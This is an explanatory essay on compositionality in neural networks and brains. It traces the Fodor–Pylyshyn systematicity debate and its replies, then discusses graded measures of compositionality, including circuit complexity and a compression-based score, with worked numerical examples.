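# Degrees of compositionality in neural networks and brains, and the case for studying simple systems first

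## What is compositionality, and why does it matter for neural networks?

A whole is compositional when its components and the way they combine determine, in a regular way, what the whole is or means. The idea comes from the study of language. In the traditional version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of an expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the expression's meaning. For example, anyone who knows the words "brown" and "cow", and knows what an English adjective does in front of a noun, knows what "brown cow" means. The usual exception is "kick the bucket", which means "die", because that meaning doesn't follow from the meanings of its words.

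According to *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024), Rudolf Carnap stated the principle of compositionality outright, with artificial languages in mind. Philosophers often credit it to his teacher, the logician Gottlob Frege, who never explicitly stated it. Theorists came to read it as a hypothesis about what happens inside a speaker only after Noam Chomsky's work on grammar in the 1950s. That later reading is the one that matters for brains and neural networks, because a language can be compositional even if a system that uses it has memorised every sentence.

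A component is any reusable part, such as a colour, a word or a step of a task. The principle of compositionality does not specify what the components are. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a frozen phrase like "a lot of" can be treated as a single unit. We therefore have to specify the components before we can say whether a system is compositional.

Systematicity is a link between abilities. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn popularised the term in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller with a phrase book might learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a gap that native speakers don't have.

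Productivity is the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of wholes from a limited set of parts. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* with a sentence that grows from "it's raining" to "she knows that it's raining" to "he believes that she knows that it's raining", and so on.

Compositional generalisation is the ability that experimenters can test most directly. It means responding correctly to an unseen combination of components, which the learner has met separately but never together. For example, a shopper who has never seen a purple toaster can still find one on a shelf.

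### Four colours and four shapes

If an object can be red, blue, green or yellow, and can be a circle, square, triangle or star, there are sixteen possible objects. A system that stores each object whole needs sixteen entries, while one that stores components needs eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, plus a rule for combining them.

The difference hardly matters at this size, but with *n* attributes of *k* values each, the first system needs *k*ⁿ entries and the second needs *n* × *k*. For ten attributes of four values each, that is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, entries compared with 40. Gathering an example of every object would be impractical, so a learner that stores whole objects will fail on nearly all the objects it meets. Describing a photograph or a sentence would take far more than ten attributes.

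Yet the two systems can behave identically on the original sixteen objects. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this point in 1985 with a toy language, which Russin and colleagues describe. Ten names and ten predicates yield a hundred sentences, and a speaker might know them through twenty word meanings and a rule, or through a hundred separate facts. Listening to the hundred sentences will not reveal which. Evans suggested teaching the speaker one sentence with a new name and seeing whether they also understand the other nine sentences with that name. Similarly, we can show a system a purple circle and then ask about a purple square. By adding one entry for purple, the system with components gains four objects, while the system with wholes gains only the purple circle.

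### What a neural network does with a combination

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its link, adds up the results, and passes on some function of the total. The input is a list of numbers that describes something, such as a red square. The representation is the vector of activity that the input produces in the inner units. The readout is the last set of weights, which turns the representation into a response. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the responses to the training examples closer to the correct ones.

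As Conklin (2025) stresses in *Information Structure in Mappings*, training usually covers only part of the space that the network will have to encode. In a small world, the experimenter chooses which part. One might train on twelve of the sixteen objects and test on the other four, making sure that every colour and every shape appears among the twelve. Otherwise the test would include a component the network had never seen, which is a different problem.

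A toy example shows why the representation matters. Suppose a network learns that a red circle costs 3, a blue circle 2, and a blue square 5, and must then predict the price of a red square.

If the representation has one unit per object, the red-square unit is never active during training, so its readout weight never changes and the predicted price is that weight's initial value. If the representation has one unit per colour and one per shape, the predicted price is a colour weight plus a shape weight, and any weights that fit the three known prices give 3 − 2 + 5 = 6 for the red square.

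Six is correct only if the shop's prices are additive. If the shop gives red squares a special discount, the second network cannot learn the exception, no matter how many times it sees the price. It would need a unit for the conjunction, which represents "red square" as a whole. The idiom "kick the bucket" also needs a representation of its own, because its meaning doesn't follow from the meanings of its words.

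### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In the 1980s a growing number of researchers, called connectionists, proposed networks of this kind as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older view, which they called Classical, that thinking operates on structured symbols, much as a computer program does. They took both sides to agree that minds have states that represent things. The two sides disagreed about how those states relate to one another.

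Their argument starts from the claim that thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They extended this to animals without language. They thought it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. They granted that this was an empirical question but said they were prepared to bet on it. They could have argued from productivity instead, but that requires the much stronger assumption that a finite brain has an unbounded capacity, which connectionists could reject.

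One explanation is that the two thoughts about John and the girl contain the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind able to form one can form the other. This requires each part to have roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs, and Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that real languages meet this condition only to some extent.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated their case against networks with the inference from "A and B" to "A". A Classical machine has the string "A and B" written on a tape. The string literally contains "A", and a single rule covers every string of that form. In a network, a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and the network would run the same under any other labels. Each inference therefore needs its own connection, and a network could infer "A" from "A and B and C" but not from "A and B". Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such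 gaps should be normal in networks, whereas minds do not have them. A designer could add the missing nodes by hand, but they replied that someone would still have to explain why every mind is systematic.

A network can still reproduce systematic thought if engineers wire it to run a symbol system, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to a network like this. But in their view, it would describe only how the brain carries out symbolic thought, and the symbols would provide the psychological explanation. Russin and colleagues present the argument as a dilemma in which networks either fail to reproduce systematic thought or merely implement a symbol system. They add that one could also read it as a single objection.

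Fodor and Pylyshyn's logic is stronger than their evidence. They ran no experiments and supported their claim that people's abilities have no gaps with examples that seem obvious. According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics commonly respond that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, or that people can be less systematic.

### The early replies

If a network has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, a red square beside a blue circle activates four units. A blue square beside a red circle activates the same four, so the network represents the colours and shapes but not which colour belongs to which shape. Similarly, a network with only one unit for each word would represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" identically.

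The common remedy was to reserve separate units for each position. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups of input units, one for each letter in a seven-letter window. But then John-as-lover and John-as-beloved are represented by different units with nothing in common, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected that this leaves systematicity unexplained.

Smolensky began the work in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) as a response to their attack. His tensor product representation multiplies the vector for each component by the vector for its role and adds up the results, so both sentences contain the same vector for John. This answers the charge that networks cannot hold structure. As for the charge that networks would merely implement a symbol system, Smolensky agreed that copying one into a network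 would miss the point, since the copy would be just as brittle. He wanted the network to process the whole vector at once, weighing many soft constraints in parallel, with symbolic rules describing the result only approximately. A limitation is that he designed the representation himself, and he doubted that the learning methods of the time could find representations of linguistic structure on their own.

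In *Connectionism and compositionality*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1993) argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks proves too much. It makes no exceptions, so if it held for all networks, it would also hold for networks that implement symbol systems, which everyone agrees are compositional. He located the fault in the step from networks with one unit per concept to networks that spread each concept over many units, which Fodor and Pylyshyn covered in a few lines. Some readers take the argument to exempt networks that implement symbol systems from the start, but Chalmers thought that this version assumes what it ought to prove.

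He also ran an experiment in which one network learned to compress active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John" into vectors of thirteen numbers. With five choices for each of three slots, there were 125 sentences of each type. A second network then learned to turn the vector of an active sentence directly into the vector of its passive, without first unpacking the words. After training on 75 pairs, it got the passive right for all 50 active sentences held back from training. The reverse transformation worked equally well.

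This is good evidence that a network can operate on structure without taking a sentence apart the way a Classical machine does. It is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the first network had already trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second. Chalmers said that his experiment was not a model of human learning, because people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form a passive.

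Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin made the challenge stricter in 1990, arguing that connectionists had to explain why minds must be systematic. Showing that a network can be systematic was not enough, they wrote, because the same architecture also permits networks that are not. Chalmers replied that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and that nobody concludes from this that human systematicity is an accident. He conceded that connectionists still had to explain how development reliably produces the right kind of network. Robert Hadley later added, as Russin and colleagues report, that one can program a Classical machine to be unsystematic too, which suggests that the demand for necessity was too strong for either side to meet.

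The question was still open in 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* listed several network models that supposedly met the challenge and judged it generally unclear whether they did.

### Behaviour and representation

Much of that unclarity comes from confusing a claim about behaviour, that the system responds correctly to unseen combinations, with a claim about representation, that the components exist inside the system as reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representation. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that most later tests measure behaviour, even where researchers present them as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Much of the case for compositionality in recent systems also rests on behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues, for example, conclude that modern networks show compositionality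 comparable to that of humans when both face the same empirical standards, but those standards are largely behavioural.

A system can behave correctly without having compositional representations. A lookup table of all sixteen coloured shapes can answer every question about them without representing colour separately from shape. Testing a system on objects held out of its training rules out a lookup table, but not every other shortcut. Vegner and colleagues give an example from animal research, in which an animal sees a pair of identical items and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Some animals passed this apparent test of the concept "same" by responding to how much variety the display contained, without grasping the relation.

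Failure is just as hard to interpret. Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about when infants understand that hidden objects still exist, partly because a distracted or bored infant fails the test whatever it knows. Similarly, a network might represent colour and shape in separate units but pass them to a later stage that has learned to handle only the twelve training objects. It would then get the red square wrong even though the earlier units correctly represented its colour and shape.

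Vegner and colleagues propose examining the network's representations directly as well as its answers. They also note that a network would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge if it behaved systematically on a test that required it to, yet had no systematic representations. Examining the representations does not settle everything, because people disagree about which ones count as systematic. For example, a decoder can recover every word of the sentence from Chalmers's thirteen numbers, but no separate piece of the vector is the word "John". Fodor and McLaughlin required the words to be actual parts of the representation, while Chalmers thought it was enough that the network could use the structure.

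## In what sense does compositionality come in degrees?

Calling one system more compositional than another can mean three things. It can mean that the system reuses components more and stores fewer combinations as wholes. It can mean that the system combines components by a more complex rule; working out who loves whom in a sentence, for example, takes a more complex rule than adding two prices. Or it can mean that the system itself is more complex, with more units, more components or more training data. A system can be high on one of these scales and low on another, so they don't form the single line that the word "continuum" suggests.

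### How much a system reuses its components

Idioms make a language less than fully compositional, but they are easy to count because each one is a separate exception. Words whose meaning depends on context are harder to count. In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges*, O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues give the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", in which both "flies" and "like" change their meaning. They also give an example of a bad argument: a feather is light, what is light cannot be dark, so a feather cannot be dark. "Light" has a different meaning in each premise, so a speaker who understands both premises has reused the word without reusing one fixed component.

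Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, avoids the problem by working with a fragment of English that leaves out idioms, context-dependent meanings and composite nouns. Duneau also points out that compositionality can belong to a language, a model's internal structure or the function the model computes. We therefore have to specify what a degree of reuse applies to, such as a network's representations.

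Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, works through a case small enough to list completely. Two colours and two shapes make four objects, and each object receives a code of two binary digits. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign the codes. Eight are compositional, with one digit for colour and the other for shape. Another sixteen, which Ren calls holistic, also give every object its own code, but they don't use one digit for each attribute. The remaining 232 give the same code to at least two objects.

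The "holistic" codes fall in the middle of the scale, although their name suggests the bottom. Suppose a blue box is 00, a blue circle 01, a red box 11 and a red circle 10. The first digit represents colour. The second represents shape, but its meaning flips when the object is red, so someone who learned it from blue objects would get the shape of every red object wrong. In all sixteen holistic codes, one digit represents a single attribute and the other depends on both.

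We could make such a code fully compositional again by complicating the rule. If the rule for reading the second digit depends on the first, the two digits determine the object in a perfectly regular way. Similarly, a dictionary could list two meanings of "light", with a rule that uses the neighbouring words to determine which one applies. There is no natural limit to how far rules can be complicated like this. Ram, Klinger and Gray's *What makes Models Compositional?* cites a 1994 result by Wlodek Zadrozny that one can define a compositional semantics for any assignment of meanings, but that doing so need not make the assignment systematic. So a high degree of reuse means little unless the rule is also reasonably simple. One response is to penalize longer rules, which is the idea behind defining compositionality by compression.

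### A ladder of combination rules

The simplest rule adds up a value for each component, as in the shop with additive prices.

At the next degree up, the context determines which component matters. Suppose a person sees coloured shapes along with a cue. When the cue is "colour", they press left for red and right for blue. When it is "shape", they press left for a circle and right for a square. Switching the cue from "colour" to "shape" must change the response to a red square from left to right, and the response to a blue circle from right to left. A sum of values can't produce both changes, because switching the cue would shift the score by the same amount for every object.

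Relations between components are even harder, because the rule has to account for which component fills which role, which differs between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". O'Reilly and colleagues think neural networks can easily learn a relation such as "left of", but something else has to determine which object is on the left. They suggest that attention could do this by marking one object as the subject.

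At the highest degree of compositionality, the result of one combination becomes a component of another. Van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, contrast "John loves Mary" with "John loves the dog that Mary loves". To understand the longer sentence, a listener has to put together "the dog that Mary loves" and then treat it as the thing John loves.

Van Gils and colleagues distinguish only two kinds of composition. Composition is flat if it happens in a single step and recursive if it is hierarchical, so "John loves Mary" is flat even though it involves a relation. In their view, a system that can bind components together can achieve recursion by repeating the same step, as long as the step also works on its own results. If they are right, recursive composition may need fewer additional mechanisms than the examples suggest.

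The rungs are only roughly in order. For example, nesting doesn't require relations, because a shopkeeper can add up the prices of the items in a bundle and then add that total to the price of another item.

### Putting numbers on the rule

Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algebraic generalization*, propose grading problems with circuits, a tool from complexity theory. They represent an algebraic expression as a circuit in which numbers and variables feed into additions and multiplications. The circuit's size is its number of connections, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

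For example, (*x* + 1)(*x* + 1) has size 6 and depth 2. Its expanded form, *x*² + 2*x* + 1, has size 8 and depth 3. Both expressions compute the same function, so size and depth describe a particular way of computing it. To grade the function itself, we would have to find the best circuit for it.

Size and depth can also rank two circuits differently. Adding eight numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes seven additions and gives a circuit of size 14 and depth 3. Adding five numbers one after another takes four additions and gives a circuit of size 8 and depth 4. The first circuit is larger but shallower, so neither is simply more complex.

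Ram and colleagues grade the computation that a model performs on a sequence such as a sentence. They describe a model as a function that merges a few items at a time, a graph that specifies which ones to merge, and a readout that turns the final result into an answer. They then ask how much a change to one word could affect the result. If each merge can magnify a change by at most a factor *c*, a path through *k* merges can magnify it by at most *c*ᵏ. The influence of word *i*, written δᵢ, is the sum of *c*ᵏ over all its paths to the end of the graph. Its relative influence is δᵢ divided by the total for all the words.

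Suppose a sentence has four words and *c* = 2. A recurrent network reads the words in order and merges each one into a running summary. The first two words pass through three merges, the third through two and the last through one, so their influences are 8, 8, 4 and 2. A network that merges the words in pairs and then merges the pairs gives each word an influence of 4. The recurrent network is more complex on both measures, since its largest influence is 8 rather than 4 and its largest share of the total is 36% rather than 25%.

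In transformers, the kind of network behind most large language models, total influence can fall while the maximum share of a single word rises. In a standard transformer, every position draws on every other position at each layer, so the number of paths multiplies with each layer. Total influence is very high, but the words share it equally. If each position can draw on only ten others, total influence falls greatly, but in a text of a thousand words, the maximum share of a single word rises from 0.1% to 10%. Whether the restriction makes the model simpler depends on which of the two numbers we care about.

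Nearly every sequence model fits this definition of a compositional function. The measure therefore describes how tangled the composition is, but not whether the model reuses components in the sense that Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about. Ram and colleagues connect the measure to generalisation by proving an upper limit on the gap between a model's error in training and on new data, for graphs in which each item feeds into only one merge. The limit grows with δ, so a high δ removes a guarantee of success but doesn't show that the model will fail.

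### Brain areas between storing and combining

O'Reilly and colleagues propose that brain areas lie along a continuum from a lookup table, which can store any exception, to a system that processes each feature independently, which can handle unseen combinations. They argue that people need some of both abilities, and that the brain achieves this by having different areas at different points on the continuum.

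On their account, the areas that evolved earlier are closer to the lookup table. In the hippocampus, which is important for remembering particular events, few neurons are active at once, so similar experiences tend to activate different neurons and don't interfere with each other. In the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, more neurons are active and their patterns overlap, which helps it pick up what many experiences have in common. They place the prefrontal cortex closest to the combining end, though not all the way there.

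The prefrontal cortex gets this flexibility partly from the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures that act as a gate. In "Max hit", the gate sends "Max" to a slot for whoever acts. In "Max was hit", the word "was" causes the gate to send "Max" to a slot for whoever is acted on. The gate works the same way for any name. But the slots have to learn through long experience to hold the items that pass through them, so O'Reilly and colleagues expect human systematicity to be limited and slow to develop.

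The proposal rests mainly on anatomy, levels of neural activity and computer models, and less on direct tests of how each area responds to unseen combinations. It also mixes two of the scales. A system that processes each feature separately reuses its components completely, yet its rule belongs near the bottom of the ladder. The gate adds a different ability, assigning roles. The basal ganglia are hard to place because the chapter groups them with the context-sensitive older areas but also includes them in the brain's most combinatorial system. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that the debate over systematicity has many dimensions and describe their continuum as an especially important one.

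### Hadley's levels of systematicity

The best-known levels of systematicity grade something else again, namely how different the test is from the training. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, distinguished three levels:

- **Weak systematicity.** The network handles new sentences after meeting every word in every position that the word can occupy. For example, it understands "John saw Tom" after training on other sentences that begin with "John" and others that end with "Tom".
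- **Quasi-systematicity.** The network also handles sentences inside other sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if it has met each embedded word in the same position in a simple sentence.
- **Strong systematicity.** The network handles words in positions where it has never met them, such as "Tom saw Mary" when "Tom" has only ever come last. Hadley later extended this level to cover new embedded sentences as well.

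Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say "this otter is chasing the other one", without having heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

A high score on new sentences may show only weak systematicity. Mark St. John and James McClelland trained a network on 1,750 of 2,000 possible sentences, and it interpreted 97% of the other 250 correctly. But each noun appeared in each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so training could have missed a noun in some position only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 held back. That is extremely unlikely if the experimenters chose the 250 at random, as Hadley inferred. So the test almost certainly measured only weak systematicity.

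Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, proposed a different set of levels, running from new sentences to new positions, entirely new components and new depths of embedding. They said that such hierarchies should be judged by how clear and useful they are, not by which one is true. They trained a network on 126 logical inferences, none of which contained the symbol *s*, and in each of five runs it then got all 162 inferences containing *s* right.

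But the symbol wasn't completely new. A separate network had built the code for *s* from the information that it stands for a proposition, like the familiar symbols *p*, *q* and *r*. Niklasson and van Gelder defended this by arguing that no person could use the made-up word "zork" properly without knowing whether it was a noun or a verb. They also noted that a network could in principle reach any one of their levels without being strongly systematic in Hadley's sense.

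A test can be very novel even when the rule is very simple. For example, one new entry for purple lets a shopper add up the price of any purple object. Ito and colleagues separate novelty from complexity by describing the training and test problems as circuits. Novelty is then the difference between the training circuits and the test circuits, and complexity is a property of each circuit.

### Is systematicity all or nothing?

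O'Reilly and colleagues argue that systematicity must come in degrees because generalisation does, as new cases can overlap more or less with what a system already knows. Defenders of the Classical view can reject this inference. As the philosopher Murat Aydede (1997) explains, Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge rests on the claim that systematicity is a law-like regularity of human thought that only a certain kind of architecture can explain. On this view, an architecture either ensures systematicity or it doesn't, so a network that gets 97% of new sentences right isn't 97% systematic. McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the premise that thought is systematic against critics who deny it.

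People perform imperfectly. Defenders usually reply that people have the full ability but lack the resources to use it every time. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this argument about productivity, using the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but almost impossible to follow. They pointed out that people often do better with more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper. None of these teaches anyone more grammar, so what people lacked must have been memory or attention.

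Limited memory explains trouble with nested sentences well, but it is a worse explanation of the Wason selection task, in which people decide which cases to check to see whether a rule holds. O'Reilly and colleagues report that people easily work out whose age to check in a bar where only those over 21 may drink, but do far worse on the same logical problem in abstract terms. It is hard to see why only the abstract version would exhaust their memory. If people solve the bar version by using what they know about bars, as a defender of the memory explanation could argue, then the abstract version, on which they do badly, is the fairer test of their logic.

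Graded scores don't refute the view that compositionality is all-or-nothing. Two pupils may each get 90 out of 100 multiplication questions right, one because they know the method but make slips, and the other because they memorised 90 answers.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, look at the kind of errors a network makes. They re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to work out the rules of small artificial languages from a few examples. Asking each question ten times, they found one language in which the network was right only 41% of the time, partly because it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "thrice". They accept that a network may misread an ambiguous rule if it then applies its reading consistently, but they require it to consistently avoid errors that follow no system.

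Taken literally, that standard would also exclude a pupil who knows how to multiply but slips when tired. If we allow for a few slips, compositionality is again a matter of degree, at least in how we judge the evidence. The all-or-nothing view is most plausible as a claim about whether an architecture guarantees a particular set of abilities, and much less plausible as a claim about everything a person or network does. The same mind can have reusable components for colours and shapes and still store idioms whole.

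### Can we rank any two systems?

The table compares four systems on the three scales. The first three deal with objects that have ten attributes of four values each.

| System | Reuse of components | Combination rule | Size of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of prices | None | None | 1,048,576 entries |
| Additive price list | Complete | Addition | 40 entries |
| Additive price list with one special offer | Nearly complete | Addition, with one exception | 41 entries |
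| English speaker | High, but with many idioms and context-dependent words | Nested relations | A human brain |

The lookup table is about 26,000 times as large as the additive price list and reuses nothing, so a more complex system can be less compositional. The price list and the English speaker are harder to compare. The price list reuses its components perfectly, while the speaker's English has many exceptions, such as idioms, but the speaker can understand relative clauses, as in "John loves the dog that Mary loves". To rank the two, we would have to decide how much weight to give exceptions relative to the ability to understand relative clauses, and nothing about the two systems determines that weighting.

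Some comparisons are still straightforward. The price list without the special offer reuses its components slightly more than the list with the offer, and the two are otherwise almost the same. In general, we can rank two systems if one scores at least as high as the other on every scale that matters to us. Otherwise, we can only compare them one scale at a time.

The scales might still rise together in practice. In O'Reilly and colleagues' account of the brain, the areas that reuse components most also tend to support the more complex rules. Even if this is found to be true of brains, it might not hold for artificial networks. When researchers make a network larger, they have to check separately whether it also reuses components more or can learn a more complex rule. A result from a small network that adds up colours and shapes may carry over to a much larger network that also adds, but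 not to an equally small one that has to deal with relations.

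## Can the degree of compositionality be defined by compression?

We can penalize a system for complicated rules by measuring how many bits it takes to write them down. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024; conference version published as *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*, 2025) bases its definition on this idea. By this definition, a representation is highly compositional if it can express many different things and yet a short rule can rebuild it from reusable components.

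### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints *x* and then stops. A very short program can print "01" a thousand times. For a record of 2,000 coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole record. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

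Conditional complexity, K(*x*|*y*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* given *y* as input. If *y* is a novel and *x* is the same novel in capital letters, K(*x*) is large but K(*x*|*y*) is tiny.

The choice of programming language matters little for large objects, because a program written in one language can run in another with a translator whose length doesn't depend on *x*. A worse problem is that nobody can compute K(*x*) in general. To know that a program is the shortest, we would have to rule out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. We can still compress *x* with a practical method. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that this gives an upper bound on K(*x*), which a better method can lower.

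In an efficient code, an outcome with probability *p* has a code length of −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of rolling a fair eight-sided die takes 3 bits.

### The four costs of a representation

Let Z be a representation recorded as a table, with one row of numbers for each input. For example, a row might hold the activity of one layer of a network as it processes one photograph. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program that prints Z first describes each row with a "sentence", a string of words from a fixed vocabulary, and then turns each sentence into a vector. The words are whatever discrete symbols make the program shortest, and they serve as the components.

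Four things add to the length of such a program:

- The language, K(*p*), where *p* gives the probability of every possible sentence. A language whose words are independent of one another takes less code than one in which each word depends on its neighbours.
- The sentences, K(W|*p*), one for each row. Likely sentences have shorter codes than unlikely ones.
- The semantics, K(*f*), where *f* is the rule that turns a sentence into a vector.
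- The leftover error, K(Z|W, *f*). The rule rarely predicts a vector exactly, so the program also has to contain corrections, and larger errors take more bits to correct.

K(Z) is the sum of the four, for the choice of *p*, W and *f* that makes the sum as small as possible. The compositionality of the representation is then

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = [K(*p*) + K(W|*p*) + K(*f*) + K(Z|W, *f*)] / [K(*f*) + K(Z|W, *f*)].

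The numerator is the length of the full description of the representation, and the denominator is the length of the description still needed once we have the sentences. The lowest possible score is 1, when the sentences don't shorten the description at all.

We no longer have to specify the components in advance, because the search for the shortest program finds them. The definition also determines how to weigh exceptions against rules, since both add bits to the program, but it's unclear whether this weighting is right.

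Elmoznino and colleagues define a separate score for how well an existing language, such as English captions for a set of photographs, fits a representation. In this score, Cᴸ(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|Wᴸ), the sentences Wᴸ are fixed and only the rule can vary. The two scores can differ greatly. If a network represents colour and shape in separate units, C(Z) will be high, but if we label the objects with arbitrary serial numbers, Cᴸ(Z) will be low because the digits are unrelated to colour or shape.

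### A worked example

This example is invented and doesn't come from Elmoznino and colleagues. Suppose a language has 10 words, every sentence is 4 words long, and all 10,000 possible sentences are equally likely. Each sentence stands for a vector of 40 numbers, at 8 bits per number. We draw 100,000 samples, the sentences predict the vectors perfectly, and the code for the language is short enough to ignore.

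Printing the vectors in full would take 100,000 × 40 × 8 = 32 million bits. Each word of a sentence takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so 100,000 four-word sentences take only about 1.33 million bits.

The number of bits needed to describe the semantics depends on how the vectors are related. If each word has its own vector of 10 numbers and the rule places four of them end to end, the program needs a table of 10 × 10 numbers, or 800 bits. If the 10,000 vectors are unrelated, it needs a table of 10,000 × 40 numbers, or 3.2 million bits.

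| Cost in bits | Table of words | Table of whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Language | about 0 | about 0 |
| Sentences | 1,330,000 | 1,330,000 |
| Semantics | 800 | 3,200,000 |
| Leftover error | 0 | 0 |
| K(Z) | 1,330,000 | 4,530,000 |
| C(Z) | about 1,660 | about 1.4 |

Ren also argues that compositional codes are easier to compress because there are fewer of them, so specifying one takes fewer bits. For the four coloured shapes in the previous section, it takes 4.6 bits to specify one of the 24 codes that distinguish all the objects, and 3 bits to specify one of the 8 compositional codes. With four attributes of ten values each, an arbitrary one-to-one code takes about 118,000 bits and a compositional one takes about 92.

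The scores in the table depend on how much data we collect. With a million samples, the sentences take ten times as many bits but the tables stay the same size, so the scores rise to about 16,600 for the table of words and 5.2 for the table of whole sentences. With 400 million samples, the table of whole sentences would score 1,660, the same as the table of words with 100,000. So when there is no error, C(Z) has no upper limit, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of samples.

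Adding some error removes this growth, but with enough samples the measure can't be used to distinguish a compositional rule from a lookup table. If each vector needs 10 bits of correction, the scores at 100,000 samples are 2.3 for the table of words and 1.3 for the table of whole sentences. As the number of samples grows, the corrections eventually take more bits than either table, and both scores approach 2.3.

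### What scores high and what scores low

The table of whole sentences corresponds to Elmoznino and colleagues' case of random clusters. The vectors fall into groups, but the groups' positions follow no pattern, so the rule has to list each position separately.

A representation that hardly varies also scores low. If every input produces the same vector, the best language has a single word and the sentences take no bits. The semantics is as simple as possible, but the numerator and denominator are equal, so the score is 1.

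Smooth, continuous representations score low because discrete words can only approximate them. Suppose the vectors in the worked example fill the 40-dimensional space evenly, so each takes the full 320 bits to encode. A four-word sentence can supply at most 13 of those bits. The other 307 are leftover error, so C(Z) is about 1.04.

This last result relies on short sentences. A computer stores each number with finite precision, so a program could instead use 40-word sentences with a vocabulary of 256 words, one for each 8-bit value. The sentences would then take all 320 bits, the error would be zero, and the semantics would be trivial. The total length would be almost the same, but C(Z) would be enormous, even if the numbers were pure noise. The definition therefore needs a principled limit on vocabulary and sentence length, or a way to choose between programs of nearly equal length.

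High scores come from rules that reuse their parts. The rule might join one vector per word, as in the table of words, or apply a few modules many times, as a computer program calls the same function in many places. Symmetry also raises the score. In the shop with additive prices, replacing "red" with "blue" lowers every price by 1, so the rule can store that difference once instead of once for every shape. Elmoznino and colleagues treat a disentangled representation, in which each component affects separate dimensions, as the extreme case of compositionality. A language in which a few words depend on their neighbours is slightly less compositional.

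### Tests on generated representations

Elmoznino and colleagues first tested C(Z) on representations they generated themselves, so they knew the program and didn't have to search for it. In the standard setup, they drew 1,000 sentences of 16 words from a vocabulary of 10. Each word had a random vector of 4 numbers. They joined the 16 vectors of a sentence into a representation of 64 numbers and added a little noise. They then varied one setting at a time, with ten random repeats of each.

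Dividing the same 64 numbers among more words raised C(Z). With one-word sentences, the word table holds 640 numbers, while with 64-word sentences it holds only 10 and the sentences can express far more. As the vocabulary grew from 2 words to 100, C(Z) rose sharply and then fell. A tiny vocabulary can't express much, and a very large one gets its variety from having many words instead of combining them. The best vocabulary size was larger for longer sentences.

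Increasing the representation from 16 numbers to 160 lowered the score, because each word's entry became longer without making any new sentences possible. That matches their intuition, but it complicates comparisons between real systems. A wider network layer, or a brain region from which experimenters recorded more neurons, could score lower for that reason alone. Topographic similarity, an older measure of whether similar sentences have similar vectors, moved in the opposite direction from C(Z) when either sentence length or dimensionality changed.

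To test dependence on context, Elmoznino and colleagues assigned vectors to groups of neighbouring words, so that a word no longer made a fixed contribution of its own. C(Z) fell as the table of vectors grew from 40 numbers for single words to 800 for pairs and 160,000 for groups of four. But the whole dataset contains only 64,000 numbers, so with groups of four, a program that stores the full table is longer than one that prints the data. They treated the program that generated the data as the shortest one, which it can't be in this case. The trend still holds, because a representation that can't be described more briefly than by printing it out scores about 1 anyway, but the scores aren't exact.

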